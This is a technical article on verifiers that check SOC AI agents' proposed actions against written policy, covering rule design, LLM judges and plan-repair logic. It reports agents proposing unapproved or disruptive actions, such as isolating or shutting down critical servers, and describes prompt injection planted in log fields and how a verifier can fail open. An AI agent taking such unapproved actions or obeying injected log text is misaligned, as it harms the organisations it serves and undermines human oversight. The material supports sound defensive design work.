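# Policy compliance checks on AI agents' proposed actions in security operations

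## What a verifier does in a security operations centre

A policy compliance check tests whether the actions an AI agent proposes follow the rules of the organisation using it. A separate program, the verifier, runs the test before anyone approves or carries out the actions. In computer security, these actions include cutting a machine off from the network, blocking an internet address and searching a customer's logs. A wrong action can halt a business, destroy evidence of a break-in or show one customer's data to another.

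### The centre and its systems

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that monitor an organisation's networks for attacks and respond to them. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from a US not-for-profit company, describes arrangements ranging from a small business with no standing team to a centre for a whole country. Some organisations hire a managed security provider, which monitors many customers on a shared system. Each customer is called a tenant, and the provider must keep each tenant's data separate from the others'.

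Analysts do the core work of a security operations centre (SOC), which is to read alerts, decide which ones point to a real attack, and respond. They receive more alerts than they can comfortably read, and many are false alarms, which is a large part of the case for automation. Limits on what an analyst may do existed before AI. MITRE advises executives to sign a charter that sets out the SOC's authority, and advises the SOC to write its response steps and escalation paths into playbooks before an incident.

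Two systems hold most of the evidence. A security information and event management platform (SIEM) collects logs from across the network in one store, compares them with detection rules and a baseline of normal activity, and raises alerts. Endpoint detection and response software (EDR) monitors individual machines. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a memorandum to US federal agencies, describes EDR as continuous monitoring of workstations, phones and servers, combined with automated responses that follow fixed rules.

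The platform for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) applies the playbooks, and in many SOCs it also holds the case files. It can carry out some playbook steps by itself, such as quarantining a system, blocking traffic or revoking a login. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack, isolate the system and disrupt a service. The danger of a fast, wrong response therefore existed before language models. The guidance also suggests bringing in lawyers or compliance specialists to work out the regulatory consequences of automating a response.

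Two further records describe the organisation itself. The configuration management database (CMDB) is the asset inventory. The Government of British Columbia's *Configuration management database (CMDB)* page defines it as a central source of information about technology assets and how they depend on one another. A change ticket records a request to alter a system, and usually who approved it. The process behind such tickets is *configuration control*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines as controlling modifications to hardware, firmware, software and documentation to prevent improper ones.

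A verifier needs the CMDB and the change tickets because an alert alone does not show who owns a server, how much depends on it, or whether somebody has scheduled maintenance on it for tonight. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that run networks and cloud services, classes CMDB entries with a named owner as authoritative. It classes tickets as advisory because free text goes stale and can carry planted instructions, but it also lists formal change requests among the authoritative sources. The sensible way to combine these two classifications is to let a verifier rely on a ticket's structured fields (the approver, the machine, the permitted hours) and keep its free text out of the decision.

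### Agents that recommend and agents that execute

An agent here is a language model that uses tools, keeps track of a task over several steps, and chooses what to do next. A playbook fails when an attack departs from what the playbook's writers expected. An agent can adapt to such an attack, but it can also make mistakes that nobody foresaw.

Some agents only recommend actions, like the copilot that Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) study in *SOCpilot*. It reads an incident file and returns a list of suggested actions for an analyst to review. It does not run tools, approve actions or change machines. Addington, in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, discusses an agent that can also act, querying the logs and then carrying out the remedy through the EDR and the firewall. He argues that if humans review every decision, such an agent becomes a recommender system and loses its main advantage,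 speed.

Practitioners have been slower to want that speed for serious decisions. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, conducted between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as drafting reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. All 25 had used language models before, so unfamiliarity does not explain the reluctance. They also said competitive pressure left them little choice about adoption, so a SOC that starts with a system that only recommends actions may later move to one that takes them.

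In practice the two kinds are points on a scale. Bilal and colleagues describe each level of autonomy by the tools the agent may use to read, the tools it may use to make changes, and the gates it cannot bypass. They write this as A_k = (T_k^read, T_k^write, G_k), where k is the level. They also separate the power to propose a change from the power to execute it, so an agent may draft a firewall rule without being able to install it. In their survey, they found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much thinner evidence for agents that make changes.

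### Two places to check

Where a check can go depends on whether the agent recommends or executes actions. A check can apply to the proposed plan, which is the ordered list of actions an agent puts forward before any of them runs. It can also apply to a tool call, which is a single request to run one function of an outside system with particular arguments, such as "isolate" with the name of a server.

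Barbieri and colleagues argue for checking the plan. An analyst who works with a copilot reads and approves the plan before any tool runs, so the plan is the first place where a bad recommendation can do harm. A plausible plan may still, for example, restore a machine before anyone has preserved the evidence on it. A check on the whole plan can catch this because it covers every proposed step and can find steps that are missing or in the wrong order. But it cannot account for what happens once the plan runs. If the first step is a log search, the results are not yet available, and the agent may well change the later steps when it gets them.

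A verifier that checks each tool call just before it runs can use the exact arguments and the current state of the systems. However, it cannot tell from a single call to restore a server that an earlier step is missing, unless it also keeps a history. Addington's system, Agent-Lock, keeps one and refers the matter to a human when an agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within a minute, even if each would pass alone.

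An agent that executes actions needs a check on its tool calls, because it can depart from a plan that passed review. If the agent only recommends actions, there may be no tool calls to check, since the analyst carries out the approved steps by hand. Where an agent proposes a plan, waits for approval and then executes it, the SOC needs to check both the plan and the tool calls.

### Decision, enforcement and verdict

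A verifier is a component, separate from the agent, that checks a proposed action or plan against the rules and returns a verdict. Access control has long split this work between two components, for which NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* gives the standard terms. A policy decision point decides whether a request may proceed, and a policy enforcement point in the request's path allows or blocks it. Under the same guidance, authorisation for one resource does not automatically grant access to another, which needs a fresh decision.

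NIST wrote its distinction between decision points and enforcement points for people and devices that want access to a company's resources, but it applies to agents with little change. The verifier is the decision point. The enforcement point is whatever sits between the agent and the firewall, the EDR or the log store, ideally a gateway that alone holds the passwords for them. An agent with its own firewall password can bypass the gateway and act against the verifier's verdict. NIST compares the enforcement point to an airport security checkpoint, which treats everyone past it as trusted and can apply no further policy to people in the boarding area. Placing the enforcement point closer to the tool reduces the area where an agent can act without further checks.

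A program cannot reliably check free prose, so the agent must submit its proposals in a fixed format, called a schema. The copilot in the SOCpilot study returns a list of action names and may use only the five in its action catalogue: collect forensic evidence, isolate a host (a single machine), reset administrator credentials, block an outgoing address and restore a host. Agent-Lock requires more detail in each proposal, which must state the type of action, its target, a justification, a risk level, the evidence with a reference to the log entry, and a way to undo the action.

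A proposal is schema-valid if it has the required fields, with the right types and permitted values. Schema validity concerns only the proposal's form, so the rules can still forbid a valid proposal, such as "Restore the finance server".

Addington uses three verdicts. *Allow* sends the action to execution, *block* returns an error to the agent, and *escalate* hands the decision to a human. Agent-Lock logs the outcome in each case. Unlike Addington, the SOCpilot verifier can also repair the plan by inserting a missing step or removing an action that lacks approval before the analyst sees the result. Both verifiers are rule-following programs with no language model, so the same proposal, rules and recorded facts always produce the same result.

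### The agent as an untrusted proposer

Addington calls the agent an "untrusted proposer" as a design assumption, without implying malice. The engineer treats any proposal as possibly wrong and builds the verifier to limit the damage a wrong one can do.

Agents make mistakes. Addington gives two hypothetical examples. In one, an agent mistakes a software update server for a malicious address and blocks it, which stops security patches across the company. In the other, an agent sees a busy domain controller, the machine that handles logins for a whole network, decides that it is mining cryptocurrency and shuts it down. Barbieri and colleagues tested two commercial models on 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC. The models proposed actions without the required approval in 36 to 87 per cent of plans, depending on the model and the prompt.

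Agents also read text that attackers have partly written. A web server commonly logs the name that a visitor's browser reports, and the visitor can put anything there, including an instruction addressed to the agent. Bilal and colleagues therefore classify log text as untrusted if outsiders can influence it. The agent may use such text to form a hypothesis, but it should not change any system on that basis without an independent check.

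If the agent is untrusted, its account of what it proposes is untrusted too. In schemas like Agent-Lock's, the agent itself fills in the risk level and its confidence in the evidence, so a verifier that accepted a "low risk" entry without checking it would leave the decision to the agent. The verifier has to get the facts that matter from a source other than the agent. Agent-Lock uses the asset inventory to look up how critical a machine is, and assumes the highest level if the machine isn't listed.

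Addington's argument that his system protects the most critical machines depends on the inventory labelling them correctly and on an attacker being unable to alter either the inventory or the verifier's code. The system therefore shifts trust from the language model to the inventory and the verifier. An organisation that neglects its configuration management database (CMDB) will get poor verdicts even from a good verifier. Still, maintaining an inventory is easier than guaranteeing the judgement of a language model that constantly processes hostile text.

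### A plan to check

Later sections return to one invented case. A managed security provider serves two customers, A and B, from shared systems. An alert fires on customer A's finance server. The provider's agent reads the alert and some of the surrounding log entries, one of which contains an outside internet address, and proposes four actions in this order:

1. Search the logs for related activity.
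2. Restore customer A's finance server from a backup.
3. Isolate that server from the network.
4. Block the outside address at customer A and at customer B.

An analyst in a hurry might approve this plan because each step is a normal response to an attack and the plan as a whole looks competent. A verifier has to answer many questions before approving it.

- Does each step name an action in the catalogue, with a target and every other required field?
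- Whose logs would the search cover? The agent has named no customer, and the store holds both.
- May the restoration come before the isolation, and before anyone has preserved the evidence on the server?
- Is a step missing that the rules require after an alert of this kind?
- Which steps need a person's approval, and does a record of that approval exist? Who can give it for customer B, which has had no alert?
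- What caused the agent to pick this address, and did that source have the authority to cause a block?
- Would the block at customer B carry information out of customer A's logs?
- Does the inventory describe the finance server correctly today, and does a change ticket permit work on it at this hour?
- If one step fails the check, what happens to the other three?
- If an analyst approves the plan now and the agent executes it an hour later, which of these answers still hold?

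## Writing governance rules that can be checked

A verifier can answer these questions only after someone has turned the organisation's requirements into rules that a program can evaluate. The programming is usually easier than deciding what a policy sentence means in cases its writer never considered, or finding a reliable record of the facts that sentence depends on.

### Where the rules come from

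NIST's current incident response guidance, the 2025 revision of Special Publication 800-61, lists outcomes that an organisation should reach, such as containing incidents, preserving data about them, and checking backups before restoring from them. It leaves the procedures to each organisation, so a SOC cannot load the guidance into a verifier as written. Somebody has to decide what evidence a responder must collect from a finance server, and how a program can check that the collection has finished.

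Change-control tickets supply more exact material in their structured fields. Customer A's contract with its security provider may also name the people who can approve an interruption to A's services, and may forbid the provider from using A's data on another customer's behalf. Some constraints come from outside the SOC. Barbieri and colleagues cite field research in which legal and insurance pressures limited the actions an organisation could safely take.

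A SOC can also find missing rules by going through old cases. When Barbieri and colleagues audited their 200 incidents, they found one gap throughout the collection: no rule required approval for isolating a host. They reviewed the gap by hand before adding a rule.

### The parts of a rule

A checkable rule has four parts. Its scope is the set of actions and situations it covers. Its predicate is a condition that a program can evaluate as true or false. Its facts each come from a named source, and its outcome is the verdict that follows from the predicate.

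For example, a policy may require that nobody restores a server before preserving the evidence on it. The rule's scope is every "restore host" action, and its predicate is true if an evidence collection for the same host comes earlier. The only fact needed to check a proposed plan is the order of its actions. If the predicate is false, the outcome is to block the restoration.

Published rule formats add fields for the people who maintain the rules. Each SOCpilot rule also has an identifier, a severity, the repair the verifier should make and a short reason for the rule. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) proposes a small language in which the rule's author writes conditions for each outcome: allow if, deny if, require approval if. One sample rule allows file operations inside a project's folder, denies any path that leads outside it, and requires approval for deleting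 a folder and its contents. A fourth outcome, *transform*, lets the verifier change the request or its result, for example by removing a password from the output.

A predicate has to check an action's arguments as well as its name, as Sigdel and Baral's experiment shows. They replayed recorded sequences of tool calls 225 times, with deliberate misuse and faults mixed in, under five levels of strictness. Lists of permitted and forbidden tools prevented none of the misuse. Adding conditions on the arguments, together with limits on calls and cost, prevented 59.7 per cent of it. But the share of tasks completed within budget and without a violation fell from 35.6 to 13.3 per cent, and to 6.7 per cent at the strictest level. The tools were simulated developer tools, so a SOC should not expect the same figures. Tool lists would still have the same weakness in a SOC, because a rule that permits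 "block address" without checking the address would let the provider's agent block any address.

### Three families of rule

Barbieri and colleagues sort their rules into three families. A mandatory rule requires an action when the incident matches a given pattern. A "prohibit before" rule forbids an action until a prerequisite has appeared. An approval rule forbids an action unless the record shows that somebody approved it. They wrote four rules for their main study:

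| Rule | Family | Requirement | Facts it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Mandatory action | Isolate the host if the logs show a reverse shell | Event type and text of the command |
| R2 | Prohibited before a prerequisite | Collect forensic evidence before restoring a host | Order of the actions |
| R3 | Approval required | Obtain approval before restoring a host | Approval record |
| R4 | Approval required | Obtain approval before isolating a host | Approval record |

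A reverse shell is a connection that a compromised machine opens back to the attacker, who then types commands through it. R1 detects one by matching a command-execution event against two text fragments, `bash -i` and `/dev/tcp/`. Barbieri and colleagues kept the pattern narrow so that ordinary administrative commands would not trigger mandatory isolation, but as a result R1 will miss a reverse shell written some other way. Every mandatory rule involves this trade-off, because its author has to describe the dangerous situation using fields that the logs contain.

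The four rules don't cover all of the provider's plan. R2 requires evidence before restoration, but no rule requires isolation before restoration, so the provider would need another "prohibit before" rule to catch a plan that restores before isolating. No rule applies to blocking an address either, so the proposed block at customer B would pass unchanged. The provider could not easily fix this by adding a rule in the same format. A rule such as "Only customer B's security manager may approve a block at customer B" constrains both a role and several entities, and SOCpilot's rules, which apply to incidents and actions, do not yet express either kind of constraint.

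### Rules that depend on the organisation's records

Agent-Lock's rules draw on a wider set of facts. Addington groups them into seven registries:

- assets, with each machine's owner and criticality tier;
- identities, with roles such as administrator or service account;
- times, including business hours, change freezes and maintenance windows;
- change tickets, with their approvers, scope and permitted actions;
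- budgets, which cap the disruptive actions an agent may take against a machine or account in a given period;
- topology, which records the systems that monitoring and logins depend on;
- provenance, which holds an estimate of how far to trust each source and field in the logs.

The central rule uses the asset registry. Machines fall into tiers from 0 to 3, and Tier-0 contains the systems that everything else relies on, such as domain controllers. Addington writes the rule as

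BLOCK ← (a ∈ A_D) ∧ (target(a) ∈ R_asset[Tier-0])

The verifier blocks action *a* if *a* belongs to the set of disruptive actions, A_D, and the asset registry puts its target in Tier-0. The examples given of disruptive actions are isolating a host, shutting it down, revoking a user and changing an access list, but the sample code checks only for the first two. The code would therefore let an agent change the access list on a domain controller, which the rule forbids. Errors like this are easy to make and hard to notice because each version looks reasonable on its own.

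Agent-Lock treats unlisted machines as Tier-0 by default. Without this default, the rule would fail open, because an unlisted domain controller would not match "Tier-0", the predicate would be false, and the agent could shut it down. But the default also stops the agent from isolating an unregistered laptop that an attacker plugs into the network. Delay makes this worse, since Agent-Lock copies the inventory hourly and caches the tiers for up to 60 minutes. For unknown machines, escalating to a human seems better than blocking, because it protects the unlisted domain controller just as well and somebody gets to look at the laptop.

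### Default deny and conflicting rules

Under default deny, a verifier blocks every action that no rule permits. Addington describes Agent-Lock as a deny-by-default system, but both of his sample functions return ALLOW by default. The Tier-0 function returns BLOCK for isolating or shutting down a Tier-0 machine and ALLOW for everything else. The other function checks the evidence behind a request to block an address and returns ALLOW for every other type of action.

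Suppose the agent proposes to isolate a domain controller. The Tier-0 function returns BLOCK, and the evidence function returns ALLOW because the action does not block an address. A verifier that accepted any ALLOW, or kept the last result, could let the agent isolate the domain controller despite the rule against it. A BLOCK must therefore override an ALLOW, which access-control engineers call *deny-overrides*.

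Deny-overrides settles the conflict but does not create a default deny. If the agent proposes "delete logs", which neither function mentions, both return ALLOW. In functions like these, ALLOW means only that the rule has no objection, and a verifier needs to keep that result separate from permission. It can then combine the results in a fixed order:

1. If any rule blocks the action, block it.
2. Otherwise, if any rule calls for a human, escalate.
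3. Otherwise, if at least one rule expressly permits the action, allow it.
4. Otherwise, block it.

The order also determines when a verifier may stop early. Agent-Lock runs its fast checks before the slow ones to save time. A verifier can safely stop when a check returns a block, because no later result can change the verdict, but after an allow it has to keep checking.

Mandatory rules can cause a conflict that this order cannot resolve. If there is a reverse shell on a domain controller, R1 requires isolating the machine and the Tier-0 rule forbids it. Blocking the isolation is probably right, because isolation could stop logins across the company, but the attacker stays connected and Agent-Lock's procedure pages nobody when it blocks an action. R1 and R4 conflict in a similar way on an ordinary server when nobody has yet approved the isolation. In its main setting, SOCpilot's verifier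 would then remove the step that R1 requires. This case never arose in the 200 incidents because none contained R1's pattern. A rule set needs an explicit provision that when one rule requires an action and another blocks it, the verifier should withhold the action and send the conflict to a human.

### Translating three sentences of policy

Imagine that the provider's policy contains the three sentences in the left-hand column.

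| Policy sentence | Scope | Predicate | Facts and their source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence before restoring a compromised machine. | Restore actions | Evidence collection for the same machine comes earlier | Order of the plan, or the EDR's record of a finished collection | Block if false |
| The customer must approve any isolation of a production server outside a maintenance window. | Isolation of production servers, outside the window | An authorised person has approved this isolation of this server | Inventory, maintenance calendar, approval record, list of approvers in the contract | Escalate if false |
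| Respond proportionately. | Every action | ? | ? | ? |

The rule about collecting evidence before restoring a system translates well into a predicate once the SOC has decided what counts as evidence. A copy of the disk may be enough for one incident, while another needs the contents of memory, which a restart destroys. The predicate also depends on when the check takes place. When the verifier checks a plan, it only needs to confirm that collection is listed before restoration. When the agent is about to call the restore tool, the verifier should require a record that the collection succeeded.

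Checking the approval sentence requires four records, and the SOC has to decide what happens when one is missing. If the inventory does not state whether a server is in production, the cautious choice is to assume that it is. The writer probably also never noticed that the sentence is ambiguous about whether a customer who replies "yes, isolate the affected servers" has approved one isolation or several.

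*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) shows how much the reading of a rule can change a measured compliance rate. The study tested a customer-service agent under an airline policy that requires confirmation before the agent changes a booking. If each change needs a separate confirmation, 66.3 per cent of the unprotected agent's changes broke the rules. If one confirmation covers a batch of changes that the agent has announced, the figure for the same behaviour is 36.8 per cent. A reported compliance rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the organisation states which reading it used.

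"Respond proportionately" is hard to turn into a checkable rule because it compares the harm an action would do with the harm it would prevent, and neither appears in any log. The provider can replace it with quantities it can calculate. For example, a budget like Agent-Lock's could cap the number of machines an agent may isolate in an hour. Sigdel and Baral propose a more general risk score, which adds weighted scores for the tool, its arguments and the context, and requires approval once the total reaches a threshold. Choosing the weights and the threshold still takes judgement. Using numbers can be an improvement because colleagues can inspect and dispute them, but an action that scores below the threshold may still be disproportionate.

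Substitutes can also fail without producing an obvious error. In SOCpilot's data, the field for a machine's criticality was a copy of the incident's severity, so a proportionality rule that compared the two would have found every response proportionate. A more faithful translation keeps the countable limits as rules and leaves the rest of the policy sentence to a human, or possibly to a language model, whose strengths and weaknesses as a judge come up below.

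### Compiling rules from a written policy

An organisation with a long policy may want help turning it into checkable rules. Yu and colleagues built NOMOS, a compiler that uses a language model to draft rules from a written policy and then checks the drafts without a language model. They tested it on customer-service and office agents, not in a SOC, but any rule author could make the mistakes it catches.

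In NOMOS a rule is data, not program code. It is a tuple

r = (id, type, tools, predicate, clause)

where *tools* lists the functions that the rule guards and *clause* is the original sentence of policy, which the system keeps so that an auditor can compare the two. The type is either *forbidden* or *precondition*. A forbidden rule blocks a tool call while its predicate is true. A precondition blocks the call until its predicate becomes true.

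When a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call and a forbidden rule allows it, because in both cases nothing has shown the rule's predicate to be true. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation. This is also why Agent-Lock needs its default for unknown machines. "Block if the target is Tier-0" is a forbidden rule, so without the default it would allow calls on every unlisted machine. A precondition such as "Allow only if the inventory shows a lower tier" would block those calls without needing a default.

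The language model must choose the predicate from a fixed vocabulary. For the study's three customer-service domains, engineers wrote 34 predicates, each with a small program that evaluates it. Separate entries list the tools that can satisfy or clear each predicate and the arguments it reads. For example, the model translated "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a forbidden rule with the predicate "cabin is basic economy", which guards the tool that changes a reservation's flights.

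Compilation has four steps:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses and records the section each one came from.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It does this five times, and only proposals that a majority of the runs agree on can survive.
3. A program checks each proposal against the tool schema, which lists the available tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
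4. A program writes out the surviving rules, with a report of every repair and rejection.

The checks in the third step only compare names in lists, so they need no further language model or theorem prover. One check detects rules that block the action needed to satisfy them. The retail policy required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else, and the model turned this into a rule that guarded every tool, including the two that perform authentication. Under that rule, the agent could never have authenticated a customer or used any other tool. A SOC rule such as "search the logs before taking any action" could cause the same deadlock if the log search itself counts as an action.

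Other checks catch less obvious faults. The model required confirmation for eight airline tools that only look things up or calculate, so a customer would have had to approve a flight status check. It also wrote rules that read an argument their tool does not have, and a rule that could not be satisfied because it required authentication in a domain with no authentication tool.

Yu and colleagues found such faults in 36.7 per cent of the 79 proposals for the airline policy and 13.2 per cent of the 53 for retail. After repairs, rejections and the merging of many duplicates, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained. In a separate test with all the checks switched off, the compiler produced 14 airline rules, eight of which could not work, and five retail rules, three of which could not work. A much stronger language model made some of the same kinds of mistake, so a better model does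 not remove the need for checking.

A rule can pass all of these checks and still misstate the policy, because they test only whether the rule can operate. The basic-economy rule, for example, also refused requests to upgrade the cabin while keeping the same flights, which the airline's policy permits. The researchers' hand-written rule had the same error. The deadlock check examines only one rule at a time, so two sound rules can still block each other's remedies.

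To catch errors of meaning, Yu and colleagues replay the rules over recordings of an unprotected agent and count how often each rule would have blocked a call in a task that succeeded. Under one telecoms policy, agents had to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, the only time a request makes sense. In the replay, the rule blocked 47 of 49 legitimate payment requests. The same predicate, attached to the tool that resumes a suspended phone line, blocked none of 44 calls. The remedy was to remove the rule from the payment-request tool and keep it on the other.

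A SOC can test rule changes by replaying them over its closed cases. Addington recommends doing this for each change before release, after a colleague has reviewed and approved it. He would let the SOC add an emergency rule faster if the rule has an expiry date and someone reviews it afterwards. The replay results need careful reading because an action in a successful case may still have broken the policy. For example, if analysts regularly skipped an approval, a correct approval rule will refuse many of their past actions.

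With the rules in force, the share of changes that violated policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline agent and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the retail agent. Yu and colleagues measured this with a separate set of hand-written rules, since a verifier checked against its own rules would always score well. Part of the airline result comes from the agent making fewer changes, 116 instead of 353. It still completed slightly more of its tasks, because a forbidden change to a booking usually counted as a failure anyway. Just over half of the remaining retail violations fell under two clauses for which the compiler had written no rule. A clause without a rule isn't enforced, so the report from the fourth step deserves as much attention as the rules.

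A SOC has reason to be cautious about borrowing rules from elsewhere. In a test with an office messaging system, the compiled rules blocked the agent from acting on any channel, person or web address that the user had not named. The rules stopped every attack, but the agent's task success fell from 90.5 to 14.3 per cent when there was no attack, because much of its legitimate work involved targets that it found by reading. An agent in a SOC also finds nearly all its targets by reading.

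### Rule engines and language-model judges

The alternative to a rule engine is a language-model judge, which reads the policy and the proposed action and returns a verdict, so nobody has to translate the policy into predicates. For SOCpilot, Barbieri and colleagues considered using a judge or putting the policy in the agent's prompt, but chose a rule engine because its verdicts are repeatable. They did not test a judge against their engine.

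Yu and colleagues compared the rule engine with a rebuilt version of PolicyGuard's approach, in which a language model judge turns a policy into checklists and applies them to each action after reading the whole conversation. In 250 simulated airline conversations, the judge needed 347 model calls and raised the average running time by 74 per cent, from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds. The rule engine made no model calls and took microseconds per decision. It was faster and cheaper, but the difference in completed tasks was too small to distinguish from chance. When the judge used a smaller model that an organisation could run on its own machines, the results were clearly worse. The agent succeeded in all five attempts on 16 per cent of tasks, against 32 per cent with the rule engine. This matters for a SOC that is not allowed to send customer logs to an outside model provider.

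Their audit shows more clearly how a judge goes wrong. They had a strong commercial model judge a sample of 160 actions and compared its verdicts with those of their hand-written rules. The two disagreed on 77. In 30 of these, the record showed that the model was wrong, as when it treated a booking made 23 hours earlier as outside a 24-hour cancellation period. In 43 the policy allowed more than one reading, in three the hand-written rules were wrong, and one remained unresolved. A rule engine with a correctly written comparison would not make the 23-hour mistake. But a judge can notice something that the rule author left out. When the model received the full policy, it also flagged 14 actions under clauses that no hand-written rule covered.

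*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) comes closer to isolating the method of judging, because it gave the same structured facts to three verifiers: a system that applied logic rules, ordinary program code with hand-written checks, and a language model with detailed instructions. Each had to decide whether to permit an agent's use of tools in 20 scenarios, some of which combined harmless steps into a harmful sequence. All three got all 20 right. Removing the explicit rules and the table of risky combinations from the model's instructions, while leaving the facts unchanged, reduced its accuracy to 75 per cent. Without its rules about combinations, the program code fell to 80 per cent and allowed four harmful sequences.

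So the written rules mattered more than the mechanism that applied them, at least in this test. The test was small and used general-purpose tools outside a SOC, and the same researchers wrote both the rules and the scenarios. Ravindran and Deochake also warn that a deterministic rule engine is not necessarily correct, since with a wrong rule it will return the same wrong verdict every time.

The measurements taken in the setting closest to a SOC concern a different task, recognising hostile instructions hidden in log entries. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tests a proxy that sits between the SOC's software and the language model and uses additional model calls to screen both the incoming text and the reply. Of 200 hostile entries, the model alone recognised 25.0 per cent and the proxy caught 94.5 per cent.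 The proxy wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. Median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on a single desktop-class machine, because each request that passed needed three model calls in sequence. The researchers consider this delay acceptable where a human reviews the response, but too long for real-time control.

Koutidis and colleagues also tried filters that need less computing power. A smaller model in front of the proxy cut the median time to 0.18 seconds, but the share of hostile entries caught fell to 58.0 per cent. A program with no model caught all 50 entries that the researchers had disguised with tricks such as look-alike letters and encoded text. They had built it to reverse exactly those tricks, so the perfect score doesn't show how it would handle others. These results don't measure policy compliance, because an agent that has read no hostile text can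 still propose an unapproved isolation, but they do show the trade-offs that model-based screening may involve with SOC-style data.

No experiment here compares a rule engine with a judge on a SOC's own policies, so the choice depends partly on what each is for. An auditor who asks why the provider isolated a server in March needs to know which rule applied, which facts the verifier used and whether the same inputs still give the same verdict. A rule engine can provide all of this if the SOC has kept the rules and the facts. A judge can give a written explanation, but running it again may produce a different verdict, especially after the vendor changes the model. A judge also processes text that an attacker may have helped to write, whereas a rule about asset tiers uses only the inventory.

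Other clauses need judgement. Whether a justification supports the proposed action, or whether isolating 40 laptops is a reasonable response to one suspicious email, depends on details that no fixed vocabulary will cover. Without a judge, such a clause goes unchecked or goes to an analyst who may already have read some 200 plans that day, and neither makes the decision deterministic.

The safest way to combine the rules and the judge is to let the judge make verdicts stricter but never looser. The rules run on every action, and their blocks stand. The judge then reviews the actions that the rules would allow and may send any of them to a human, with its reason. An unnecessary referral takes a few minutes of an analyst's time. If the judge misses a bad action, that action has still passed every written rule and would have proceeded without a judge anyway. For "respond proportionately", the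 provider would write a rule that caps isolations per hour and ask the judge to flag responses within the cap that look excessive.

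## Checking a proposed plan against the rules

Once the rules are written, a verifier can apply them to the whole proposed plan. For SOCpilot, Barbieri and colleagues built a verifier that edits the plan so that it follows the rules and records every edit.

### How SOCpilot repairs a plan

The input is a list of action names in the order the agent proposed them. A filter first drops and logs any name that isn't in the action catalogue. It doesn't replace "quarantine server" with "isolate host", for example, because a wrong replacement would add an action the agent never proposed.

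The verifier then makes three passes over the list. The paper numbers only the second and third, but its description of the repairs implies a first.

1. **Mandatory actions.** If the incident's logs match a mandatory rule and the list lacks the required action, the verifier inserts it.
2. **Prerequisites.** If an action appears without its prerequisite before it, the verifier inserts the prerequisite. It repeats this pass until nothing changes, because an inserted action may have a prerequisite of its own.
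3. **Approvals.** If an action needs approval and the incident file contains none, the verifier removes the action. In an alternative setting it keeps the action and leaves the decision to a human.

Each repair produces a violation record with the rule, the type of violation and the edit. The paper works through a plan that contains only a restoration, which nobody has approved:

| Stage | Plan | Violation record |
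|---|---|---|
| Input | [restore_host] | |
| After pass 1 | [restore_host] | None |
| After pass 2 | [collect_forensics, restore_host] | R2, order violation: inserted collect_forensics |
| After pass 3 | [collect_forensics] | R3, approval required: removed restore_host |

The final plan complies with all four rules, but it no longer recovers the server. An analyst who saw only the last line could mistake it for the agent's own advice, so the records need to appear next to the plan.

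A repair procedure must also terminate. The first and third passes apply each rule once, so only the second could run forever. Suppose one team writes "collect evidence before isolating a host", to capture live connections, and another writes "isolate a host before collecting evidence", to stop the attacker from tampering with the evidence. The second pass would turn the plan [isolate] into [collect, isolate], then [isolate, collect, isolate], and so on. SOCpilot's verifier therefore checks the ordering rules before it applies them. If it finds a cycle, or a rule that makes an action its own prerequisite, it stops and escalates the faulty rule set. Without cycles, every chain of prerequisites ends, because the catalogue is finite.

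The procedure should also be idempotent, which means that running it on its own output changes nothing, so V(V(p)) = V(p) for every plan p. Otherwise the content of a plan would depend on how many systems had sent it through the verifier. Barbieri and colleagues reran the verifier on its repaired plans and found no further changes, but this test covered only R3 and R4, the two rules that had produced edits. Both edits were removals, which are the easy case because an unapproved action that is already gone can't be removed again.

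A separate test of insertion used a larger set of 14 candidate actions and 18 candidate rules. Over the 200 incidents, 17 of the rules fired and every type of repair ran, including a chain of three ordering repairs. This shows that the insertion code works, but not how often real plans need it.

### When one repair undoes another

The following example, derived from the published rules rather than reported by Barbieri and colleagues, traces the conflict between R1 and R4 pass by pass. Suppose the logs show a reverse shell, nobody has approved an isolation, and the agent proposes only [collect_forensics].

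- Pass 1 inserts isolate_host, because R1 requires it.
- Pass 2 changes nothing, because R2 concerns only restoration.
- Pass 3 removes isolate_host, because R4 requires an approval and there is none.

The output is [collect_forensics], the same plan the agent proposed. It still breaks R1, and the attacker's connection stays open. The verifier has recorded two violations and two repairs, so a report that counted repairs would show both problems as fixed.

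The paper's rule table lists isolate_host both as the action R1 requires and as one that needs approval. According to the text, the verifier applies mandatory and approval rules once each, in a fixed order. The check for faulty rule sets would not catch the conflict, since it looks for cycles among ordering rules. The idempotence test could also miss it, because a second run would insert and remove the same action again, leaving the output unchanged despite two more edits. R1 never fired in the study, so the results could not reveal the problem. Anyone who adopts the released code should test this case first.

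Withholding the isolation may well be right, since R4 is meant to stop unapproved isolations. The problem is that the plan looks finished even though it contains an urgent, unanswered request for approval. In the deferral setting, the isolation would stay in the plan for a human to approve or reject.

The outcome is worse in a second derivation, where the managed security provider has added the missing rule that isolation must come before restoration, and customer A has approved the restoration but not the isolation. Given [restore_host], pass 2 inserts the evidence collection and the isolation. Pass 3 then removes the isolation, leaving [collect_forensics, restore_host]. The verifier accepts this plan, which restores the server while the attacker can still reach it, even though the new rule forbids this.

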